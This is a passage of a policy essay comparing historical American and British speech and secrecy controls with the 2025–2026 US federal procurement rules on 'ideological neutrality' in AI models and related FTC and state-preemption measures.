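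After *Dennis* the government indicted more than a hundred other Communists. In *Yates v. United States* (1957), the Court held that the act covered urging people to take action but not teaching that revolution is right. It ordered the acquittal of five of the fourteen defendants and allowed new trials for the other nine, but the government chose not to retry them. Mass prosecutions under the act soon stopped, although it is still law.

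The timing doesn't fit any theory in which controls rise and fall with the rivalry. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, less than four months after *Yates*, and the most dangerous years of the Cold War were still to come. The changes before the ruling were mostly domestic. The Korean War was over, the Senate had censured Joseph McCarthy, the senator most associated with the hunt for communists, and Earl Warren had become chief justice. Some members of Congress responded by trying to strip the Court of its power over such cases, but they failed in 1958.

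In *Terrorism and Political Tolerance toward "Fellow Travelers"*, Peffley, Hutchison and Shamir propose that the public will deny basic liberties to domestic groups it associates with a foreign attacker, depending on how strong the association is. During the Cold War, Communist Party members could be such a group. In an AI contest, the suspect is more likely to be a foreign company or its product.

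### Secrecy, which lasts longer

In 1908 the British government proposed a tougher secrets law and withdrew it after newspapers protested. Three years later, during a naval arms race with Germany, a German gunboat arrived at Agadir in Morocco and caused a diplomatic crisis. The government brought back a similar bill, presented it as a measure against spies, and got it through the House of Commons in under an hour. Section 2 of the Official Secrets Act 1911 made it a crime for an official to pass on any official information, however trivial, without permission, and for anyone else to receive it knowingly. Parliament replaced it in 1989.

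This is the clearest case I know of peacetime rivalry changing a democracy's speech law, because the failed bill of 1908 shows roughly what would have happened without the crisis. The bill also shows that officials already wanted the law and had been waiting for a chance to pass it.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covered information on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them. The category applied to a private physicist's own calculations as well as to government files, so lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe.

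In 1954 Congress loosened its controls on nuclear information so that private companies could build nuclear power stations, but it kept the legal category of "restricted data". In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar material. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the law was constitutional, and the category still exists.

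Secrecy law restricts a technical subject regardless of political opinion, which partly explains why it lasts. Few voters want to discuss bomb design, but more than 900,000 had voted for Debs for president. On the second comparison question, about named viewpoints, the atomic rules are very different from China's, and the Smith Act was more similar to China's.

| Control | Began | How it ended | Time |
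|---|---|---|---|
| Committee on Public Information | April 1917 | Wilson closed it in August 1919 | 2 years |
| Sedition Act | May 1918 | Congress repealed it in the winter of 1920–21 | Under 3 years |
| Punishment of anti-war advocacy | June 1917 | Supreme Court rulings, ending with *Brandenburg* in 1969 | 52 years |
| Smith Act prosecutions for advocacy | June 1940 | Supreme Court, in *Yates*, 1957 | 17 years, 6 of them after *Dennis* |
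| FBI Counter Intelligence Program | 1956 | The FBI ended it in 1971, after burglars stole and leaked its files | 15 years |
| Section 2, Official Secrets Act | August 1911 | Parliament replaced it in 1989 | 78 years |
| Atomic "restricted data" | August 1946 | Congress loosened it in 1954 but kept it | Still in force |

### What threat does to public opinion

There are few cases, and nearly all are American. Cross-national studies cover more countries, but they measure attitudes and institutions far more often than speech law.

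The best-known study of foreign threats and tolerance is Marc Hutchison and Douglas Gibler's *Political Tolerance and Territorial Threat* (2007). It used World Values Survey interviews from 33 countries in the 1990s, which asked people which group they liked least and whether its members should be allowed to hold office, teach or demonstrate. People whose countries were involved in disputes over territory were less tolerant, even after the study adjusted for individual differences such as education. Disputes over other matters had much less effect.

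In *The Territorial Peace*, which tests the same idea in 36 countries, Gibler explains why threats to land should have different effects from other threats. An attack on the homeland could end in occupation, so ordinary people feel the danger and look to their leader for protection. Gibler (2010), in *Outside-In*, adds that opposition politicians then rally behind the leader, who uses the opportunity to centralise power. Miller (2022), in *Individual-level expectations of executive authority under territorial threat*, found that people in threatened states were more likely to prefer a leader whom the legislature could not check. Karreth, Tir and Gibler, in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, link lasting territorial threats to democracies' return to authoritarian rule.

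These are correlations, and authoritarian governments may be the ones that start border disputes. Tolerance can also fall without a foreign enemy. *The Independent Effects of Civil Conflict on Domestic Political Tolerance* (Hutchison, 2014) found that civil conflict lowered tolerance across 32 countries. *External Threats and Domestic Public Opinion* (Weeks, 2014) argues that the move from freedom towards order is more likely in non-democracies, where leaders have more room to exaggerate a threat.

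If territory is what matters, the race with China should have quite different effects in different democracies. Americans don't expect a Chinese occupation if an American laboratory falls behind. People in Taiwan have reason to fear one, and India has a disputed border with China, so this research would predict the most public support for controls in those two places. However, Gibler treats India as a rare exception because it has remained a democracy despite the conflict over Kashmir.

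A more recent study, *The impact of external threats on support for democracy* (2026), has a stronger design. It uses a large European survey that was already under way when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Chance largely decided who answered before the invasion and who answered after, so a difference between the two groups probably reflects the invasion. Among 20,373 people in 13 countries, trust in institutions and satisfaction with democracy fell, while support for democratic principles did not change. That contradicts the idea that people rally to the state and abandon their principles, though the study captures only the first weeks or months.

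The kind of threat also matters. In *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat*, Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2020) compared six kinds among 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories. People who feared violence tended to hold conservative cultural views, while people with economic fears tended to hold left-wing economic views, though the pattern varied by country. For most people, an AI race is closer to an economic threat than to a violent one.

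### After September 2001

Between November 2001 and January 2002, shortly after the September 2001 attacks, Darren Davis and Brian Silver of Michigan State University surveyed 1,488 Americans by telephone. They asked people to choose between a civil liberty and a security measure on specific issues. According to the university's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), 84 per cent were concerned about another attack, yet 55 per cent were generally unwilling to trade constitutional protections for safety. Although 92 per cent opposed government investigation of non-violent protesters, 60 per cent thought that schoolteachers should not have the right to criticise anti-terrorism policy in class.

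Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, found that the more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties, and that this effect depended on how much they trusted the government. In the tables for Davis's later Russell Sage Foundation book, people who felt no threat and never trusted the federal government chose the civil-liberties answer 67 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 50 per cent for people who felt threatened and always trusted it. Black respondents were more protective of civil liberties than white respondents at every level of fear. Davis attributes this to their seeing the government, as well as terrorists, as a possible threat.

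These differences are real, but fear alone explained little. Its correlation with support for civil liberties was –0.24 in the first survey, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation between people, and –0.13 in the third, in 2004, which accounts for less than 2 per cent. Support for civil liberties recovered a little over the same period. Davis, in *Negative Liberty*, attributes the recovery to declining trust in the government, and notes that the most anxious people were the most likely to lose confidence in it.

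Polls show the same sharp rise followed by a decline. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, 49 per cent of Americans thought it would be necessary to give up some liberties, according to Pew Research Center (2001), but by March 1996 only 30 per cent did. Gallup (2002) asked whether the government should take every step to prevent terrorism even if those steps violated basic liberties. Agreement fell from 47 per cent in January 2002 to 40 per cent that summer, and was 25 per cent when Gallup repeated the question in 2011 (Charisma News, 2011).

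Laws did not recover as quickly. Six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, and it later renewed the act's main provisions several times. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records under the act only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed the practice. A government therefore needs public support for only a few weeks to establish a control that lasts, as long as nobody repeals the law.

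### A contest without a war, over private technology

Much of Lasswell's mechanism depends on civilians being bombed. AI competition doesn't expose them to that danger, so the fear that he thought would make people accept a monopoly of opinion is mostly missing. The competition may not unite politicians either. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021) tested whether a foreign threat reduces partisan division in the United States, partly with a survey experiment about China, and found little support for the idea. How people responded depended on the domestic politics of the time. A president who invokes China to justify a speech rule is therefore likely to face resistance from the other party.

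Other differences make controls easier to impose and keep. Most of the controls of 1917 and 1918 lost their justification when the First World War ended. If AI competition is a continuing contest, as Anthropic prefers to describe it, there will be no armistice to prompt Congress to repeal new ones. Wilson's government also had to prosecute speakers one at a time, whereas a modern government can influence millions of AI answers through a handful of companies, without any citizen noticing a loss that polls could measure.

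Private ownership of a technology can help or hinder state control of information. The American government owned the first atomic weapons and the material in them, so it could control who learned about them from the start. It never had that control over encryption, the technology for keeping messages secret. In the 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a weapon that people needed a licence to export, and posting the code online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own code, sued. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Software companies had also lobbied for looser rules, because foreign competitors were selling strong encryption that they could not export.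 Their commercial interest favoured free speech in this case, and international competition helped to remove the control.

Companies that want government money are in a weaker position, and the space race offers a close precedent. Alarmed by Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958, which funded student loans and fellowships so that the country could catch up in science. Students who took the money had to swear that they did not believe in the violent overthrow of the government or support any organisation that taught it. The oath named a forbidden belief, but it applied only to people who accepted federal funds, required no prior approval of speech, and carried no penalty for refusing beyond going without the money.

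Without the race, Congress would have had no loan programme to attach a condition to. Senator Karl Mundt had the condition added, but its wording came from the 1950 law that created the National Science Foundation, seven years before Sputnik. Harvard, Yale and other universities pulled out of the programme in protest, and Congress repealed the requirement in 1962. Harvard could afford to refuse the money, and Congress heard about its refusal because it was public. A company bidding for a defence contract may not be able to afford to refuse, and its refusal may not be public.

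## Ideological conditions in American government purchasing

The loyalty oath of 1958 bound only students who took federal money. On 23 July 2025 President Trump set a similar rule for AI companies through a *procurement condition*, a term that a supplier must accept to sell to the government. His executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Officials took another fifteen months to turn the order into standard contract language, and they changed the wording substantially.

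### The order

The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's output unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them.

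That exception makes the rule much easier to satisfy. Trump directed the White House budget office to let vendors reveal their ideological judgments by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results, and to avoid asking for the weights where practicable. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda", in a report republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025). Chilson is right about the sentence on encoded judgments. But the sentence before it, on neutral tools, has no such exception, so a strict official could still reject a model whose maker had disclosed everything.

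Trump's order leaves little doubt that the ideology he meant was DEI, under which it includes "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". It gives three examples of model behavior it objects to. One model changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, the Pope and Vikings in its pictures. Another refused to draw images celebrating the achievements of white people but drew them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

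The order does not regulate the private market, where it advises the government to be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models". But every new government contract for a language model must require compliance with the principles. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

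### What vendors must disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued its instructions in December 2025 as memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo repeats both principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". It covers any language model an agency buys, except in national security systems, where OMB only encourages agencies to follow it. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

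Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, the summary documents that developers publish about a model's training and tests, guidance for users, and a way for users to complain about biased answers. Large developers already have most of this on their websites. Agencies must also set up their own procedures for staff to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for a second, longer set of disclosures. It includes:

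- the system prompt, especially any instructions for questions where the evidence is incomplete or open to interpretation
- the kinds of output that the company's filters block
- the results of the company's bias tests, such as pairs of matching questions about opposite political positions
- any training done outside the United States, and in which country
- any change made to comply with the rules of another government.

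OMB's request about other governments would reveal whether a company had adjusted a model for Chinese censors or for European law. Read literally, the request also covers California, because it applies to every government "other than the U.S. Federal Government".

OMB also tells agencies to label these requirements "material to eligibility and payment". This label gives an agency grounds to terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. It may also expose the vendor to the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly lies about something material to payment can owe three times the government's loss. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, raised this risk in its *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026).

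Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memo from the opposite side for letting vendors evaluate themselves and putting little scrutiny on existing contracts. Agencies have to add the terms to an existing contract only where practicable or when they extend it. The Energy Department passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May 2026 in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026).

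### Three versions of a contract clause

Many agencies buy software through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts they can order from. GSA published the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a forbidden dogma, which OMB had avoided doing, and omits the exception in Trump's order for judgments that the user can see. A vendor that disclosed its model's political leanings would therefore have complied with the order but broken the clause. However, the clause only required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to comply.

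The draft also gave GSA the right to test a model at any time for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors", using its own benchmarks, which it did not have to show the vendor. If GSA found a problem, it could suspend the model until the vendor fixed it.

Another provision prohibited the model from refusing government requests because of the vendor's own policies, though the vendor would not have had to retrain it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also concerned whether a supplier's usage rules can bind a government customer. China's test requires models to refuse listed questions, while GSA wanted no refusals based on company policy. In both cases, officials rather than the company would decide when the model refuses.

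GSA published its second draft on 17 June. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), the draft dropped the ban on refusals and the mention of DEI. But it now required vendors to "ensure" neutrality, so trying to achieve it would not be enough. The law firm Venable (2026) quotes a new ban on embedding ideological judgments through "training data selection, fine-tuning", documents that the model looks up, or system prompts, which together cover nearly every step in building a chatbot.

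More than 75 companies and groups sent comments, and many of them objected to the parts about neutrality. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), an article on the news site FedScoop. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, told GSA that firms which only resell or host someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality". BSA pointed out that the draft ordered contractors to detect and reduce bias, yet its neutrality rule seemed to forbid the filters they would use to do so. BSA also argued that engineers could not build to a standard like "nonpartisan" when the government kept the test secret, and asked for a duty of reasonable effort instead.

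The final clause largely gave BSA what it wanted. It took effect on 19 October 2026, although contracting officers could use it from the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that puts "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first and acknowledges uncertainty. GSA also dropped the word "historical", which had preceded "accuracy" since the order.

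Every version of the clause has kept GSA's power to test models. GSA may still check a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and it may now suspend the model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to an unresolved problem. Contractors must report any material change that makes the output more biased or less truthful within seven days. The clause overrides a vendor's own terms of service where they conflict, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

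| Text | Treatment of ideology | What the vendor promises | What the vendor risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, July 2025 | Bars "dogmas such as DEI" and hidden partisan judgments | Compliance with both principles | Termination and removal costs, after time to fix |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | Same principles, no mention of DEI | Disclosure, and correction of violations | Termination for default |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Names DEI, bans partisan judgments even if disclosed | "Commercial efforts" | Suspension until fixed, removal costs |
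| GSA draft, June 2026 | Bans "ideological dogmas" and lists methods | To "ensure" compliance | The same, with a cap on costs set for each contract |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | No ban, but tests for "unsolicited ideological content" | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy | Suspension at any time, removal costs up to 25% of the order |

Nobody has defined "unsolicited ideological content", and that matters even for ordinary questions. Suppose a housing official asks a chatbot for a short history of the Federal Housing Administration, which has insured mortgages since 1934. An accurate history would mention that for decades the agency steered its insurance away from Black neighbourhoods. But the official did not ask about race, and the order lists "systemic racism" among the concepts of an ideology it calls destructive. The vendor can't know in advance whether the answer will be tested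 by an evaluator looking for unrequested ideology, who might mark it down for including this fact, or by one checking accuracy, who would mark it down for leaving the fact out.

Two of the clause's critics told FedScoop that they worried about this discretion, though both welcomed the new text (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared that the phrase could be code for a decision that certain content "is 'ideological' and therefore we won't work with you". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the accuracy wording to "force the hand of a vendor", but that the shorter clause left less room for it. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, noted that GSA's options were limited while the executive order stood. Contractors must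 still hand over documents and testing methods related to the Unbiased AI Principles on request, even though the clause no longer lists the principles.

### The Pentagon keeps the original wording

A day after GSA's softer clause took effect, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent military buyers a memo on the same order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that he wrote that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. He attached three templates, which buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase. Officials use one to choose how much transparency a purchase needs, another tells bidders what documents to send, and the third supplies contract language.

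The Pentagon's templates are meant to "document, solicit, and enforce" the principles, which GSA had just removed from most of its clause. A company that sells the same chatbot to both agencies may therefore promise neutrality to the Pentagon but only reasonable efforts at accuracy to GSA. The Pentagon's contracts matter more to the companies. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) describes these agreements as a way into larger contracts, which the administration could use as bargaining chips.

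### Whether neutrality is neutral

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, argues that the order makes companies conform to the administration's own beliefs while claiming to ask only for truth. The center says these beliefs include that climate change isn't real and that the government should not recognise transgender people. It also argues that the wording is loose enough for an agency head to use it against a chatbot that reported on a security lapse in the agency.

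Civil rights groups have a more technical objection. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told the AP that there is "no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works for everyone. A model that keeps the biases of its training data is not neutral. Google said its image tool drew Black and Asian Founding Fathers in February 2024 because the company had overcorrected for the tendency of such systems to draw lighter-skinned people. The law firm Baker Botts warned that under the March draft, officials might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as forbidden ideology, even though some state laws increasingly require them.

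Defenders can accept all of that and still object to the way Google did it. A user who asked for the Founding Fathers got a false picture and had no way of knowing that the company had adjusted the results. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advised Trump, called the adjustment "100% intentional" and claimed that large teams at these companies wrote such policies into their systems. A rule requiring companies to disclose their adjustments would help users of any political opinion and treat conservative and progressive companies alike. M-26-04 comes fairly close to such a rule, but the order's list of dangerous ideas undermines it, because every item comes from the political left. An official who followed only the two principles would object equally to a model told to treat systemic racism as a settled fact and one told to treat it as a myth, while an official who followed the order's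 examples would look only for the first.

### The government as a customer

The best legal argument for the order is that it concerns what the government buys. Few people would say an agency violates free speech by choosing one encyclopedia over another, and a chatbot that answers the public on an agency's website is close to being the agency's own voice. American courts give the government a good deal of freedom when it buys or funds speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let it fund family-planning projects on the condition that they did not counsel patients about abortion. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court accepted a vague instruction to consider "decency" in awarding arts grants, reasoning that imprecise wording does less harm when the government is a patron than when it punishes people. That reasoning weakens the legal objection that "ideological"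 is too vague.

But this freedom has limits. In 2013 the Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule also controlled what they said outside the programme. And in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case brought by a Kansas rubbish haulier who had criticised the county's commissioners, it held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech.

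An agency can probably refuse to buy a chatbot that lectures tax officials about gender, but it probably can't cancel a contract because the company's public chatbot insulted the president. The hard cases concern training. If a vendor can satisfy the government with a separate system prompt, the condition affects only the product the government buys. If it has to retrain a model that it also sells to everyone else, the condition looks much more like the HIV rule. No court has decided this, and the Brennan Center doubts that many companies would sue, given the cost of litigation and the administration's record of retaliation. The center cites a lawsuit in which Amazon alleged that the first Trump administration had moved a $10 billion cloud contract to Microsoft to punish Jeff Bezos, the owner of *The Washington Post*.

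### Effects on the public's chatbots

The Brennan Center expects changes made for the government to reach the public too, because companies build their government and consumer products on the same models. A student researching climate change would then get much the same answer as an official at the Environmental Protection Agency. The center says companies might comply by filtering out whole subjects, adding hidden instructions to treat Trump's orders as authoritative, or training models on articles that deny climate science. It says they might also change nothing and merely advertise their models as neutral.

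The contract documents leave open whether the conditions would affect only the government's version of a model or the public version too. GSA's March draft provided for tests of the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and M-26-04 includes questions about tools that let an agency add its own instructions to the vendor's. A company could meet those terms without changing its public product. But the final clause calls for reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model, and a developer trains a model once for all its customers.

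There is very little evidence that vendors have changed their public models because of the order. OpenAI told the AP the day after the signing that its work to make ChatGPT objective already satisfied the order. Microsoft declined to comment, xAI praised Trump's AI announcements in general, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and Palantir did not immediately respond. Some companies had already moved in the direction Trump wanted. Google withdrew and repaired its image tool in 2024 after public ridicule. In February 2025 OpenAI rewrote its guidelines for ChatGPT to stress intellectual freedom, and that April Meta said it was working to correct a leftward lean in its Llama models. These changes came before the order, so it cannot have caused them, although Trump's election may have prompted those in 2025.

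Later changes are harder to attribute. Tests of political bias can show that a model's answers have shifted but not who wanted the shift, and vendors give the most revealing documents to agencies in confidence. Under GSA's March draft, officials could not release a vendor's confidential material unless the law required it. With a disclosure rule like this, the agency learns more about the model but the public does not.

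### Beside China's values clause

Within days of the order, reporters and former officials compared it with Chinese policy. The AP report exists in two versions that differ on this comparison. The copy published by the television station WCCB Charlotte, *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, says the order "mimics China's state-driven approach" to shaping AI. The Star's copy lacks that sentence and instead says the order marks "the first time the US government has explicitly tried to shape" the ideology of AI. The Star's copy is almost certainly the revised version, because it contains almost everything in the other plus later details such as xAI's new defence contract. The "first time" wording therefore replaces "mimics", which should not count as the AP's considered judgment.

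Jim Secreto, a former Biden official, thought the order resembled China's playbook because it used state power against "disfavored viewpoints", and he called its use of contracts "softer but still coercive". Chilson answered that the order does not require companies to produce or withhold any particular output, and that a ban on encoding ideology is "the exact opposite of the Chinese requirement".

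The texts mostly support Chilson. China's values clause imposes a positive duty to take the state's side, while no version of the American rule requires a model to affirm a particular belief. Secreto has a point, though, that the order's list of progressive ideas amounts to an ideological requirement. By October 2026 GSA had removed both the list and the ban from its clause, leaving an undefined category that officials can define case by case. China's companies face similar uncertainty about what counts as "harming the nation's image", but a wrong guess can shut down their whole service.

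On the other comparison questions, the difference is large. The American condition applies only to companies that sell language models to the government, so a developer can avoid it by forgoing federal contracts. It doesn't require approval before a model is released to the public, although an agency does examine the product before buying it, as any customer would. A vendor that violates the condition loses the sale, owes up to a quarter of the order's value in removal costs, and may face a false-claims case. The vendor can take the dispute to court, but it would have to rely on its contract or the Constitution because the executive order expressly creates no right to sue.

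### Whether the race produced it

The strongest evidence connecting the order to AI competition is that Trump signed it on the day he published his plan for winning the AI race. The Heritage Foundation had already linked the two causes, and the Brennan Center treats the order as part of the administration's strategy for AI dominance.

The reasons Trump gave in the order have nothing to do with that contest. The order never mentions China or any foreign competitor, and it uses the word "race" only to mean ethnicity. The event behind it was Google's embarrassment over its AI-generated images seventeen months earlier. According to the AP, David Sacks and other investors had pushed the idea on podcasts and social media for more than a year. Sacks asked Chris Rufo, an activist known for his campaigns against diversity programmes at universities, to help define "woke", and Rufo has confirmed that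 he helped.

The government would probably have made such a rule without any AI race, because Trump had already twice imposed similar terms, unrelated to AI, on contractors. In September 2020 he barred federal contractors from giving their staff training that promoted certain ideas about race and sex. A federal judge blocked that provision three months later, partly on free-speech grounds, and President Biden revoked the order in January 2021. In January 2025 Trump ordered contractors to certify that they ran no illegal diversity programmes and made compliance with discrimination law material to payment. OMB took the same approach in M-26-04. The rule grew out of American arguments about diversity, and there is no sign that its drafters used China's rules as a model.

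Competition with China still helped create the spending that carries the condition, just as competition with the Soviet Union helped create the student loans after Sputnik. Its influence is clearer in other parts of the GSA clause, such as the March draft's ban on foreign AI systems, which GSA later softened.

During the fight over the clause, the appeals to AI competition came from the companies. Nvidia submitted a letter, signed by more than 230 firms, that tied American leadership in AI to open models, which anyone can download and modify, and argued that the draft would shut those models out of government work. BSA warned that the clause would slow the government's adoption of AI, against Trump's wishes. GSA then revised the clause, relaxing its demands on both open models and neutrality.

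## Other pressure on American AI developers

A company that sells nothing to the government can ignore the purchasing rules, but officials can still accuse it of deceiving consumers, demand its documents, ask to test its models before release, or stop government suppliers from using them. These powers differ greatly in what they can force a company to do. Only the deception cases and the demands for documents have much to do with how chatbots answer political questions.

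### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order on state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It starts from foreign competition, which his order on "woke AI" never mentioned. Trump wrote that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies need freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. He wanted a single, light national standard to replace the rules of fifty states.

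He also complained that states were making companies "embed ideological bias within models". His example was a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models "to produce false results". That law concerned automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, so it had little to do with political bias in chatbots.

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict who will repay a loan, and the model approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants. Colorado's original law could have made the developer liable for that gap, so the developer might have adjusted the model to bring the two rates closer. On Trump's theory, the state would then have made the company falsify a truthful prediction. That is right if the original prediction was accurate, but if the model learned from years in which banks turned away Black borrowers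 who would have repaid, the original prediction was wrong and the adjustment may have corrected it. The bank could find out by checking who actually repaid, whereas the order treats the unadjusted output as true from the start.

A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump's order gave tasks to four federal bodies. The Justice Department had to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws, including any that make models "alter their truthful outputs", and make the states that had them ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require such changes to outputs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, had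 to consider a national AI reporting standard that would replace conflicting state ones. The order places no direct requirements on AI companies. Trump also told his advisers to leave child-safety laws and states' own purchases of AI alone when they drafted a national law.

The Justice Department set up its task force in a memo of 9 January 2026. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March. S&P Global reported that two Republican members of Congress had asked the department to include Colorado's law and New York's law on the most advanced models.

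The FCC is in the weakest position to apply pressure. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, told Congress that the agency would open the proceeding Trump asked for and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. The agency had already raised the subject in September 2025, in an inquiry into local obstacles to building telephone and internet lines. The FCC can override state rules that prohibit companies from providing telecommunications services, and the inquiry asked whether AI laws might have that effect, according to Digital Policy Alert. A law about hiring software seems unlikely to stop anyone from laying cable. California's attorney general and 23 others wrote to oppose the idea, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Even if the FCC went ahead, the standard in Trump's order covers what companies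 report about their models, not what the models may say.

Colorado replaced its AI law before any court ruled on it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued the state, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Polis had voiced doubts when he signed the original act in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it once. Other states, by contrast, were increasingly passing AI laws six months after Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

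By late November, the federal attempts to override state AI laws still consisted of an executive order, a legislative proposal and a draft agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Only Congress could clearly override the states. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Republican and one Democrat, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, none of which concerns a chatbot's opinions.

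### Accuracy as a consumer right

The FTC's proposal could have a much broader effect. On 1 July 2026, nearly four months after Trump's deadline, the agency voted 2–0 to ask for comments on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems.

Federal law already forbids deceptive business practices, meaning statements, omissions or conduct likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC claims that AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", that their products try to answer users accurately. If so, a company deceives its users when it secretly trains a model towards some other goal. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the agency's example of a developer that distorts factual answers to correct what it believes are "historical injustices". A model's unintended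 errors don't count as deception, though a company's lies about how often they occur might.

The agency then applies this reasoning to state laws. A company that altered its model to comply with a state law would still be deceiving its users and couldn't use that law as a defence. A state law that required the deception would conflict with federal law and be preempted. The main example is again Colorado's act, which the FTC (2026) described as coercing companies to advance "the state's ideological objectives".

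A company can avoid deceiving users by clearly telling them what it has trained its model to do. But the FTC wants more than a line "buried in terms of service", and even a prominent notice may not be enough if later advertising gives the impression that the product simply provides the best answer. Arnold & Porter is unsure whether it would be enough for a company to announce that its model follows anti-discrimination law.

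The statement would be guidance, as the law firm Steptoe notes, so it couldn't by itself force a company to change a model. The FTC would have to investigate the company and bring a case. It generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order, often lasting twenty years, and fine the company for each breach. A developer under such an order might spend two decades justifying to federal officials how it tunes its models, so many would agree to change their training or add an on-screen notice long before facing one. Companies that adapt someone else's model for their own customers could face the same risk, even though they don't control how the model was built.

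Arnold & Porter expects companies to deny ever having made the supposed promise, and to argue that "objectivity" and "ideological objectives" are too vague to enforce. They can also argue that deciding how a model answers is an editorial judgment, which the First Amendment protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to bring about its own idea of ideological balance. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not "install itself as the arbiter of truth". The FTC would probably answer that it was only punishing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

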